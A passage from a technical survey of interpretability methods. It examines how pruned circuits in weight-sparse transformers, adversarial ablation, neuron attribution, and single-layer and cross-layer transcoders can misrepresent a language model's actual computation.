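The control shows that almost all of the effect at "cherished" comes from redirected attention. Without the control, "cherished" would look more important than "sweet".

The control measures the size of an effect, so it can't show whether a direction is the right one. The MLP direction in GPT-2 fails the control because patching it removed 46.7 per cent of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP removed none. But the halfway direction in the three-neuron network would pass if the researcher compared it with all three neurons, because both patches give an output of 5. It would fail only if the researcher treated the disconnected and dormant neurons as a separate component, as an MLP is separate from the residual stream that bypasses it.

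## Pruned circuits in sparse transformers that solve the task another way

Training a direction to change a model's output can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Similar problems can arise when researchers use training to choose which components belong in a circuit. The best-documented case involves models that OpenAI designed to have circuits small enough to read.

### Models with few connections

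In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly all the weights, the numbers by which it multiplies activations, are non-zero. Each neuron reads from and writes to all the channels, the separate numbers that make up the residual stream, so its role is hard to follow. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), an OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, so the team doesn't expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

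The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, the team looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream.

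Every node gets an on/off switch, with the same setting for all prompts and tokens. A node that is off outputs its mean over the training text. Gradient descent then adjusts the switches, but not the model's weights, to minimise

task loss + λ × number of nodes switched on

where λ determines how heavily each extra node counts. Finally, the team picks the circuit size that just reaches a target loss. This is usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

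The team fixed a level of performance and measured the size of the circuit needed to reach it, whereas a recovery score measures the performance of a given circuit. When they compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

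### OpenAI's checks and doubts

Ablating the circuits themselves destroyed performance. The team also interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and used activation patching to confirm their descriptions of individual nodes.

Their most convincing evidence comes from a circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. They say the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The average should therefore shrink as a list gets longer, until the model closes a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list could also make the model add an extra bracket. These tests support the explanation more than a low task loss does, because they check predictions about the full model on inputs not used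 in the pruning.

In an appendix, the team acknowledges that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, the circuits did much worse when the excluded nodes were set to values resampled from the training text instead of to their means. Swapping node values that supposedly had the same meaning preserved performance on only some of the tasks.

They still preferred replacing activations with their means to patching in values from a paired prompt. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name intact, and a circuit can pass without the nodes that copy it. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include those nodes.

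The pruned models were also often overconfident or underconfident. The team corrected this by rescaling and shifting the models' final logits, but wrote that it was unclear whether this was principled in general.

### A replication with a nonsense task

In early 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. Drori did the research in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a mentored programme at the AI company. He trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on simple stories. The replication mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. On two of the three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller.

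Drori then checked whether the circuits work the way the full models do. In the simplest task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense, so that a male name required "is" and a female name required "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody would expect a language model to contain a mechanism for it. The loss covered the whole vocabulary, so the circuit had to favour the required word over every other word, not just the other answer.

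The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori found this somewhat reassuring, and the nonsense task could serve as a control, like the autoencoders with random parts. If the real task had also needed 30 nodes, the small size of its circuit would have been no evidence that the model does the task that way. But 30 is still a small number, and a low loss with 30 nodes doesn't show that the full model performs the task.

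The nonsense circuit probably has some basis in the model, which represents whether a name is male or female because it needs this to choose pronouns. The search may have found that signal and then removed whatever normally prevents it from producing "is" or "when".

### Circuits that work differently from the model

The circuits for real tasks also differed from the models they came from. One pronoun circuit used a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last word to the name, but pruning had removed the nodes that determine where the head attends, so in the circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the head could copy information only from nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In the full model, the head's other nodes also carry information, so attending equally to every word would mix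 in information from the rest of the sentence. Someone who studied only the circuit would miss the step in which the model locates the name.

An ablation of the circuit, like the one OpenAI used, might not reveal this difference. The nodes that respond to names could also be necessary in the full model, even though the full model combines them with a step that the circuit lacks.

Pruning also changed the meaning of individual nodes. For a simplified version of the indirect object task, Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. At the end of the sentence, another node indicated the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but its value in the full model did not depend on that name. In a circuit for choosing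 between a full stop and a question mark, a third node separated questions from statements only after pruning.

To see whether such differences affect behaviour, Drori pruned one model on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve all of these sentences in two ways:

- It can choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- It can choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

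The task loss doesn't distinguish between these rules, but they give opposite answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 per cent of same-gender sentences and 89 per cent of the others, so it must mainly use the first rule.

Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and data orderings, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. On same-gender sentences, many of these gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, which means they used the second rule. The full model may contain a weaker version of that rule, which would help explain why it does slightly worse on same-gender sentences. Even so, a researcher who ran the pruning only once could easily have ended up with a circuit that gets almost every same-gender sentence wrong, and could not have detected this from its score.

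### The layer-normalisation loophole

Drori identified one way a small circuit can get an inflated score. Before a transformer computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the final activation by its overall size. Pruning removes most of what the model writes to the residual stream, which shrinks the activation. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever is left.

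Suppose ten nodes each write 1 unit in the direction that favours the right answer, while the rest of the model writes 30 units at right angles to that direction. Pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and 0.5 of the 30 units.

| | Towards the right answer | At right angles | Overall size | Signal after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 30 | 31.6 | 0.32 |
| Pruned model | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
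| Pruned model, divided by the full model's size | 1 | 0.5 | 31.6 | 0.03 |

The circuit supplies a tenth of the original signal, but after normalisation its signal is almost three times as strong as the full model's. To prevent this amplification, Drori recorded the values that the full model's normalisation divides by on each input and used them in the pruned model too. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so the amplification had made them look more compact than they were.

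Fixing the normalisation didn't reliably make the circuits behave more like the model. In the larger of two sparse models, circuits found with fixed normalisation did better on same-gender sentences, but in the smaller one they did worse. Drori was surprised and suggested this might be due to luck, because all the runs for a given model and task shared settings from a single tuning search. Drori still thinks fixing the normalisation is right in principle.

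### How removals cancel

More generally, a search over many possible circuits can remove nodes whose effects cancel each other on the same input. The misleading averages in causal scrubbing came instead from errors that cancelled across different inputs.

Suppose six nodes add +5, −4, +3, −3, +2 and −1 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. The total is 2. A search that tries every subset will find that the +2 node alone gives the same total, because the other five add up to zero. This circuit has one node and a perfect score, although four of the five nodes it leaves out have a larger effect than the one it keeps.

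Six nodes have only 64 subsets, but there are about 10<sup>57</sup> ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000. Gradient descent can find a combination that works without trying them all, and the objective rewards smaller combinations. If the goal is to produce a particular answer, gradient descent can also remove the nodes that oppose that answer, which is probably how the nonsense circuit works.

Drori cites earlier studies in which similar searches of networks with random weights found subnetworks that performed well on image tasks. The weights were never trained, so the performance came entirely from the choice of which parts to keep. A commenter compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task well. Drori replied that those subnetworks still have to be trained.

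OpenAI's comparison of pruning methods may reflect the same effect. Training the switches gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated individual effects, which the team counts in favour of training. Some of the advantage may well be real, because a ranking can miss nodes that matter only in combination. But trained switches can also exploit cancellation, and the task loss doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from each.

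### Is sparse training at fault?

Drori argues that the results are evidence against the pruning method and do not settle whether sparse training is worthwhile. That seems right, although OpenAI's main evidence for sparse training is a comparison of circuits found by pruning. A method that finds more faithful circuits could shrink or widen the roughly 16-fold difference in circuit size. Drori recommends developing such a method and then repeating the comparison.

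The replication also differs from the original in ways that might make its circuits less faithful. Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros instead of means because zeros usually gave smaller circuits, though one commenter had generally found the opposite. Drori later thought that means might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Drori's models were also smaller than most of OpenAI's and worked on stories instead of code. The results therefore don't show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong. Successful predictions about the full model support the bracket circuit in particular.

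A better measure is also hard to define. Drori ranked nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit did badly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning, so they may only keep the model's activations within their normal range. Drori wasn't convinced that an explanation needs to include them.

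Researchers can also study sparse models without pruning them for a particular task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) uses an automated process based on a language model to test whether people can understand individual weights across all the training text.

### Letting an adversary restore what the circuit leaves out

A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition (splitting a model's weights into simpler parts) had found similar problems and proposed a remedy. The researcher would still choose which nodes to keep, but an adversary would choose which of the others to remove, trying to make the loss as high as possible.

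In the example with six nodes, the adversary would restore the nodes that contribute −4, −3 and −1. The logit difference would fall from 2 to −6, so the one-node circuit would fail the test. Restoring nodes at random, called stochastic ablation, is a milder test. Of the 32 ways to restore some, all or none of the other five nodes, 21 still favour the right answer, 9 favour the wrong one and 2 tie.

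Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested this idea on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the activation and writes one direction in the output. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position in the text. A second network estimates the importance *g* of each subcomponent at each position, from 0 to 1. During a test, the subcomponent is multiplied by

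*g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

where *r* is also between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength. Setting every *r* to 0 gives the ordinary test, in which everything unimportant disappears. Stochastic ablation picks *r* at random, and adversarial ablation adjusts it by gradient ascent to increase the error.

The team trained the decomposition with the random and adversarial tests but deliberately left out the ordinary one. They report that training on it makes it trivial to get a nearly perfect score without capturing more of the model's computation.

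They then looked for the subcomponents that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table compares a small circuit found with the ordinary test to a larger one found using random and adversarial ablation.

| Circuit | Everything else removed | Random strengths | Adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
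| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

On the ordinary test, the six subcomponents outperform the full model, scoring 153 per cent when their performance is divided by the model's. But the adversary reduces their probability for "her" to almost nothing by changing only subcomponents left out of the circuit as irrelevant. Using random ablation during the search produced a circuit of 14 subcomponents, but its probability for "her" also fell below 0.0005 against the adversary.

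The small circuit is still partly right, because its six subcomponents are almost exactly the strongest ones in the two main pathways of the larger circuit. One pathway passes the princess's gender to the next word, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. The same six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they aren't all that matters, because the full model also has to suppress other continuations. In Drori's case of repurposed nodes, by contrast, the circuit is misleading even about the parts it includes.

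A circuit that passes only the ordinary test can also lead to wrong conclusions in later experiments. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model closes an angle bracket in "< u , v >". Removing the relevant output subcomponents of layer 1's attention from the full model reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from a circuit with everything else absent, the probability stayed at about 1. A researcher working only with the circuit would conclude that layer 1's attention doesn't matter. When they instead set the other subcomponents to adversarial strengths, the same removal reduced the probability to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

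### How well adversarial ablation works

These results suggest that adversarial ablation is a considerable improvement, but it leaves some problems unsolved. The larger circuit kept about three-quarters of the model's probability for "her" against the adversary, and the team interprets the drop as a sign that the circuit still misses part of the computation. The larger circuit is also 25 times the size of the small one, and the team did not try to explain all of it.

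The result of the test depends on how hard the adversary tries. In the princess example, the adversary had four steps of gradient ascent, both during the search and in the final test. For the decomposition as a whole, the team tried longer attacks and measured the KL divergence from the full model:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
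| 320 | 40.22 |

At 160 steps or more, the decomposition is not robust at all. But an explanation shouldn't be required to withstand an unlimited adversary. Suppose 100 inactive mechanisms each add noise of +0.1 or −0.1 to the output. With random signs, the total is typically around 1 in size. An adversary that removes all the negative contributions leaves about 50 positive ones, which add up to 5. This could change the answer even if the explanation includes everything the model normally relies on.

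To limit this, the team makes the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of inputs when evaluating the decomposition. Strengths that exploit noise on one sentence are unlikely to do much damage on the others, while a real omission should matter on many of them. This doesn't help with a circuit for a single sentence, such as the one about the princess, so noise may account for part of the small circuit's collapse. The team has no fully satisfactory rule for how much robustness to require, but suggests considering which ablations a researcher is likely to perform.

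The decomposition also loses a fair amount of the model's performance even without an adversary. The loss rises from 2.71 for the full model to 2.84 with random strengths, a level the model had reached after 27 per cent of its training. With only the important subcomponents, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The model had reached those levels after 8 to 12 per cent of its training.

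Bushnaq and colleagues did these experiments on a dense model, so they don't show how large OpenAI's or Drori's circuits would become under the same test. If the nonsense task were repeated with the adversary, and no small nonsense circuit could be found while the real pronoun circuit stayed small, that would be good evidence that the remedy works.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues also report small circuits with high scores in a January 2026 study of how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons scored close to the ideal of 1, and its complement scored close to 0.

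A commenter on Drori's post suspected that recent work on neurons might have the same problem as the pruned circuits, but had not checked. Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects most methods that find circuits by removing everything else without an adversary.

There is a good reason to expect less of a problem here, because Arora and colleagues did not train switches to minimise the loss. They gave each neuron an attribution score, which estimates its effect on the answer:

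attribution = change in the neuron's activation between two inputs × estimated effect of a small change in that activation

They calculated the second factor with a simplified version of the model, with attention and normalisation fixed, and then kept the neurons with the highest scores. They evaluated the circuits on 40 pairs of sentences per task that they had not used to calculate the scores, although these followed the same templates. To change the circuit, they varied only the number of neurons they kept, which makes it much harder to assemble a set of removals that happen to cancel. Drori expected circuits based on attribution to be more faithful for a similar reason, but wanted someone to test this.

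Some doubt remains because the excluded neurons were all fixed at their means together, so their effects could still cancel by chance, or the circuit could depend on their all being absent at once. Researchers can also choose the attribution method for its score. Arora and colleagues tried two and preferred the one that gave smaller circuits with better results, though choosing between two methods leaves far less room to exploit the score than setting thousands of switches. An adversary that restored some of the excluded neurons to their normal values would directly test whether the remaining 200 are enough.

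## Transcoders that reproduce the output by other steps

A pruned circuit consists of the model's own components, even if it uses them differently, whereas a transcoder's features are learned separately. Training only requires its output to resemble that of the layer it replaces, so the transcoder can reach the right output by steps the layer never takes. Researchers at Anthropic call a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same steps as the original.

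### Why replacing a computation is riskier

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders by minimising

squared distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output + λ × total feature activation

where λ determines how strongly the training favours sparsity. They call the first term the faithfulness loss. They judged a finished transcoder by how much it raised the model's next-token loss. Both measures depend only on outputs.

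Researchers use transcoders because they make circuits easier to trace, without having to follow the signal through thousands of neurons. An earlier feature's contribution to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, which researchers can calculate from the transcoders' weights. But they are then reading the steps of the computation from the transcoders' weights instead of the model's.

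Chris Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, contrasts transcoders with autoencoders, which replace only a representation. Olah argues that if an autoencoder's features are understandable and account for the activation, the description may be awkward to work with but won't mislead anyone. A transcoder also models how the output depends on the input, and it can get this wrong even when its features are understandable and its error is low. The tests with artificial activations suggest that Olah's view of autoencoders is too generous, since they can rebuild an activation well from the wrong features.

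Suppose a layer copies a number *a* to its output, and a second number *b* happens to equal *a* throughout the training text. A transcoder that copies *b* instead has zero error on that text, even though its weights connect the output to the wrong input. Its output is also wrong whenever *a* and *b* differ.

Olah points out that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the model, because it has to match the model after every layer. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after each step would probably be the same program. Transcoders can also do better than autoencoders, as one did in Korznikov and colleagues' small story model, even though predicting the output from the input is a harder task.

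### A memorised data point

Olah's toy model is a layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer finds almost exactly the same pairs of neurons.

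Olah then made one fixed input, *p*, account for 5 per cent of the data. The input *p* has a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to *p* and outputs *p*, and its features for the first three numbers stopped responding to *p*. The transcoder had therefore memorised *p*, which the layer handles like any other input.

The transcoder learned the extra feature because the training rewards sparsity. Without this feature, *p* activates three features, one for each number. With it, *p* activates only one, and the output is the same. Since *p* is 5 per cent of the data, this reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.05 × 2, or 0.1. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined whether such features formed.

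A simplified version with invented weights illustrates the consequences. It uses only the first three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and leaves out negative values. One feature has an activation of ReLU(*x* + *y* + *z* − 2) and adds it to all three outputs. Another has an activation of ReLU(*x* − *y* − *z*) and adds it to the first output. Two similar features do the same for the second and third outputs, one for each.

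| Input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the training data contained only *p* and inputs with a single non-zero number, this transcoder would have no error on that data, but it would still be badly wrong about inputs with two non-zero numbers.

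A feature like this isn't always a mistake, because language models memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should have features for them. A researcher who finds such a feature has to check the model to learn whether the model memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the Jacobian

As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. In the simplified example, the layer and the transcoder have the same output at (1, 1, 1). But if *x* rises by 0.01, only the first of the layer's outputs rises, while all three of the transcoder's do. Their Jacobians therefore differ, which shows that the transcoder reaches the same output by different steps.

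Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference to the training loss. Comparing complete Jacobians would be extremely expensive, so Olah estimates the difference from random directions *v*:

penalty = average over *v* of ‖J(layer)*v* − J(transcoder)*v*‖²

In the toy model with the repeated point, this removed the memorising feature. The features for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated.

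Olah names two problems with Jacobian matching. The transcoder may be able to improve the match artificially by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which have steep slopes but are active so rarely that they barely reduce sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, the Jacobian contains one large effect for that feature and nine small ones that an explanation needn't reproduce. Olah describes the note as preliminary, asks readers to have low confidence in it, and does not claim that Jacobian matching is the ideal solution.

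### Jacobians in language models

Researchers can also use the Jacobian to test a transcoder after training. They usually report the cosine similarity between the two tables of slopes. In the simplified example, the similarity at (1, 1, 1) is 0.58.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, measured this similarity in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. For transcoders, it appeared to fall as the transcoders got larger. A different design, which replaces the MLP with a few active linear transformations per token, did substantially better with the same number of active parts. But Lindsey and colleagues point out that a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to at most 50 independent directions of change, however well it has learned the layer. Part of any mismatch therefore comes from sparsity and is not evidence that the transcoder uses the wrong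 mechanism.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a similarity of only about 0.3 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Features that closely copy a single neuron of the original MLP accounted for nearly all of it, scoring about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together scored about 0.05. The other features also tended to change more when the researchers retrained the transcoder from another random starting point.

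Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with a simpler stand-in, made by keeping only the most active neurons and applying a trained linear correction to their output. This had a higher reconstruction error than the transcoders, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original ones. So some of what transcoders learn lowers the reconstruction error without affecting what the model does. They tested only small changes to the input, and they are unsure whether the model uses the remaining features in some other way. Those features represent some concepts that no single neuron isolates, such as particular two-word phrases.

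### A two-step computation in one step

An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This is useful because models often amplify the same information over several layers, and one cross-layer feature can represent this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

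A shorter path may also omit a step that the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues mention a possible case, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder does not show this reinforcement.

Nobody knows which version is right for that prompt, so *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper by Georg Lange and colleagues, uses a network built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

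- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
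| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed every output perfectly, but it replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table made of eight first-layer features, and never activated a feature in the second layer. Four of the eight each activate for one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activate when one of the XORs is false.

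A single step is enough because the table can treat each combination separately. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for the input (+1, −1, +1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. Three more terms of this kind cover the remaining true cases.

An ordinary transcoder for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, and its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. Reconstruction therefore can't distinguish the right account from the wrong one, but ablation can. Cutting the connection between the original network's two layers stops the network from computing the answer, whereas the lookup table implies that this connection isn't needed.

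### Why extra decoders cost almost nothing

A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Some transcoders directly limit the number of active features. In these, an active feature counts once toward the limit no matter how many later layers it writes to, but a new feature in a later layer would add to the count.

Ameisen and colleagues instead use a penalty that grows with the length of a feature's decoders. However, they join all the decoders into one long vector before measuring it. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has a length of √9, or 3, while nine separate features would have a total length of 9. The penalty also levels off as the length increases:

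penalty for one feature = λ × tanh(c × decoder length × activation)

With c and the activation both set to 1, the penalty is 0.995λ for the feature that writes to nine layers, and 0.76λ each, or about 6.9λ in total, for nine separate features. Training therefore favours doing as much as possible with features that are already active, whether or not the model computes the result in later steps.

Lange and colleagues suggest either measuring each decoder's length separately and adding the lengths, which would remove the discount for joining decoders, or letting each feature write only to the next few layers. They had tried neither. A reader who tried separate lengths while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were spread over the layers, which suggests that the discount is not the whole explanation.

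### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma

If the explanation is right, cross-layer transcoders for real models should rely heavily on early layers, because features there can write to the most layers. The team trained cross-layer and ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The ordinary transcoders, trained together under otherwise matched conditions, had similar numbers in every layer.

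In Gemma-2-2B, the team measured how much the features in each layer contributed to the predicted token. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers, while with ordinary transcoders it built up steadily across the layers. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so some of the difference may come from other training choices.

The crowding is less extreme in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and let it distribute 360 active features freely among the layers. Layer 16 received the most, about 14, and layer 36 received fewer than one. The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, so a faithful transcoder might also produce much of this pattern. But layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, received almost as many features as layer 16. Like Lange's team,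 Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early features being able to write to every later layer with little extra penalty.

Lange's team also examined how Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT licence, a standard software licence, with "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The two kinds of transcoder suggest different mechanisms:

- **Ordinary transcoders.** One group of features favours any form of "sell", and another favours present-tense verbs in lists. The model seems to combine a general grammatical pattern with some memorised details of the licence.
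- **Cross-layer transcoder.** Features that favour "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which mostly identify particular tokens. The model seems to have memorised the whole passage.

The team found no counterpart to the present-tense features in the cross-layer transcoder, so they checked whether those features do anything outside the licence. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell" and had a similar effect on a licence the team had made up.

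These results show that the model responds to such a direction in other texts, which makes the cross-layer account look incomplete, but they don't show that the model uses the direction when it recites the licence. As with patched directions, a change can affect the output through a normally inactive pathway. The team accepts that the model may use a shallow lookup here, in which case the intermediate step would be an artifact of the ordinary transcoders. When the mechanism is unknown, disagreement between two transcoders shows that at least one is misleading, but not which one.

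Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from two other cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, and the correlations between these two measures were between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the connections across layers are unfaithful. However, a feature that the model does compute over several layers would not closely match a single neuron either.

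### Does the mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

Readers of the work on skipped steps disagreed about how much the lookup table matters. One asked for inputs on which the table and the network give different outputs, such as numbers other than +1 and −1. This reader considered a wrong mechanism a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should also work on new data, but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, since two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

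Another reader asked whether it matters that the transcoder uses one step, given that one layer is enough for the task. Lange replied that a one-step account cannot be faithful to a network that takes two steps, and that a transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task.

The hand-built network supports both sides. The four-term table described above gives the same final answer as the network for every input between −1 and 1, not just the 16 used in training, so it is enough for a researcher who only needs to predict outputs for inputs in that range. Outside that range, the two can differ. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the network outputs 1 and the table outputs 0.

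The table fails when a researcher changes something inside the network. Setting e, f, g and h to 0 always makes the network's answer 0, but the table predicts no change. People often want explanations in order to edit a model or monitor an intermediate step, so I think Lange's stricter requirement is the right one for claims about mechanism. In practice, it means an explanation has to predict the effects of interventions as well as the response to new text.

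### How Anthropic scores its replacement models

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the same 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoder for each had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku. When they replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model at once with a transcoder, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was demanding because they had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

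To study a particular prompt, researchers use a more accurate version of the replacement model, called the local replacement model. It adds the transcoder's errors back as constants and keeps attention fixed, so its output equals the original model's exactly, whatever the transcoder has learned. Its recovery score would therefore always be 100 per cent and would provide no evidence about the mechanism.

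They therefore score the attribution graph, a diagram of how the input tokens, active features and errors influence one another and the predicted token. The errors appear as separate nodes that nobody can interpret. Two scores measure how much of the influence avoids them:

- The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the input tokens through features, without starting at an error node.
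- The **completeness score** is the average share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from an error node, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output.

Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its influence from one feature and 20 per cent from an error, and the feature gets half of its own influence from the input and half from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The completeness score lies between 0.5 and 0.8, because it counts the non-error share of each step separately.

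| Transcoder | Model | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 10 million features | 18-layer research model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary, 10 million features | 18-layer research model | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Cross-layer, 452 active features per token | Qwen3-8B | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-layer, 360 active features per token | Qwen3-8B | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The first two rows come from Ameisen and colleagues and the last two from Zhuo and colleagues, who used different prompts. Both scores describe influence inside the replacement model, so neither tests whether the original model takes the same steps. Shorter paths also tend to raise the replacement score, because each extra step is another chance for influence to come from an error. If 20 per cent of the influence at every step came from errors, 2.3 steps would give a score of about 0.60, and with 22 per cent, 3.7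 steps would give about 0.40. These rough estimates are close to the published 0.61 and 0.37. Most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage could therefore come from its shorter paths, including any that are short because they skip a step.

The replacement score also depends on how many features are active. Zhuo and colleagues compared four designs, and the one with 452 active features had the worst reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score. They attribute that score to the additional features, which provide more paths for influence.

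### Checking the graph by intervening on the model

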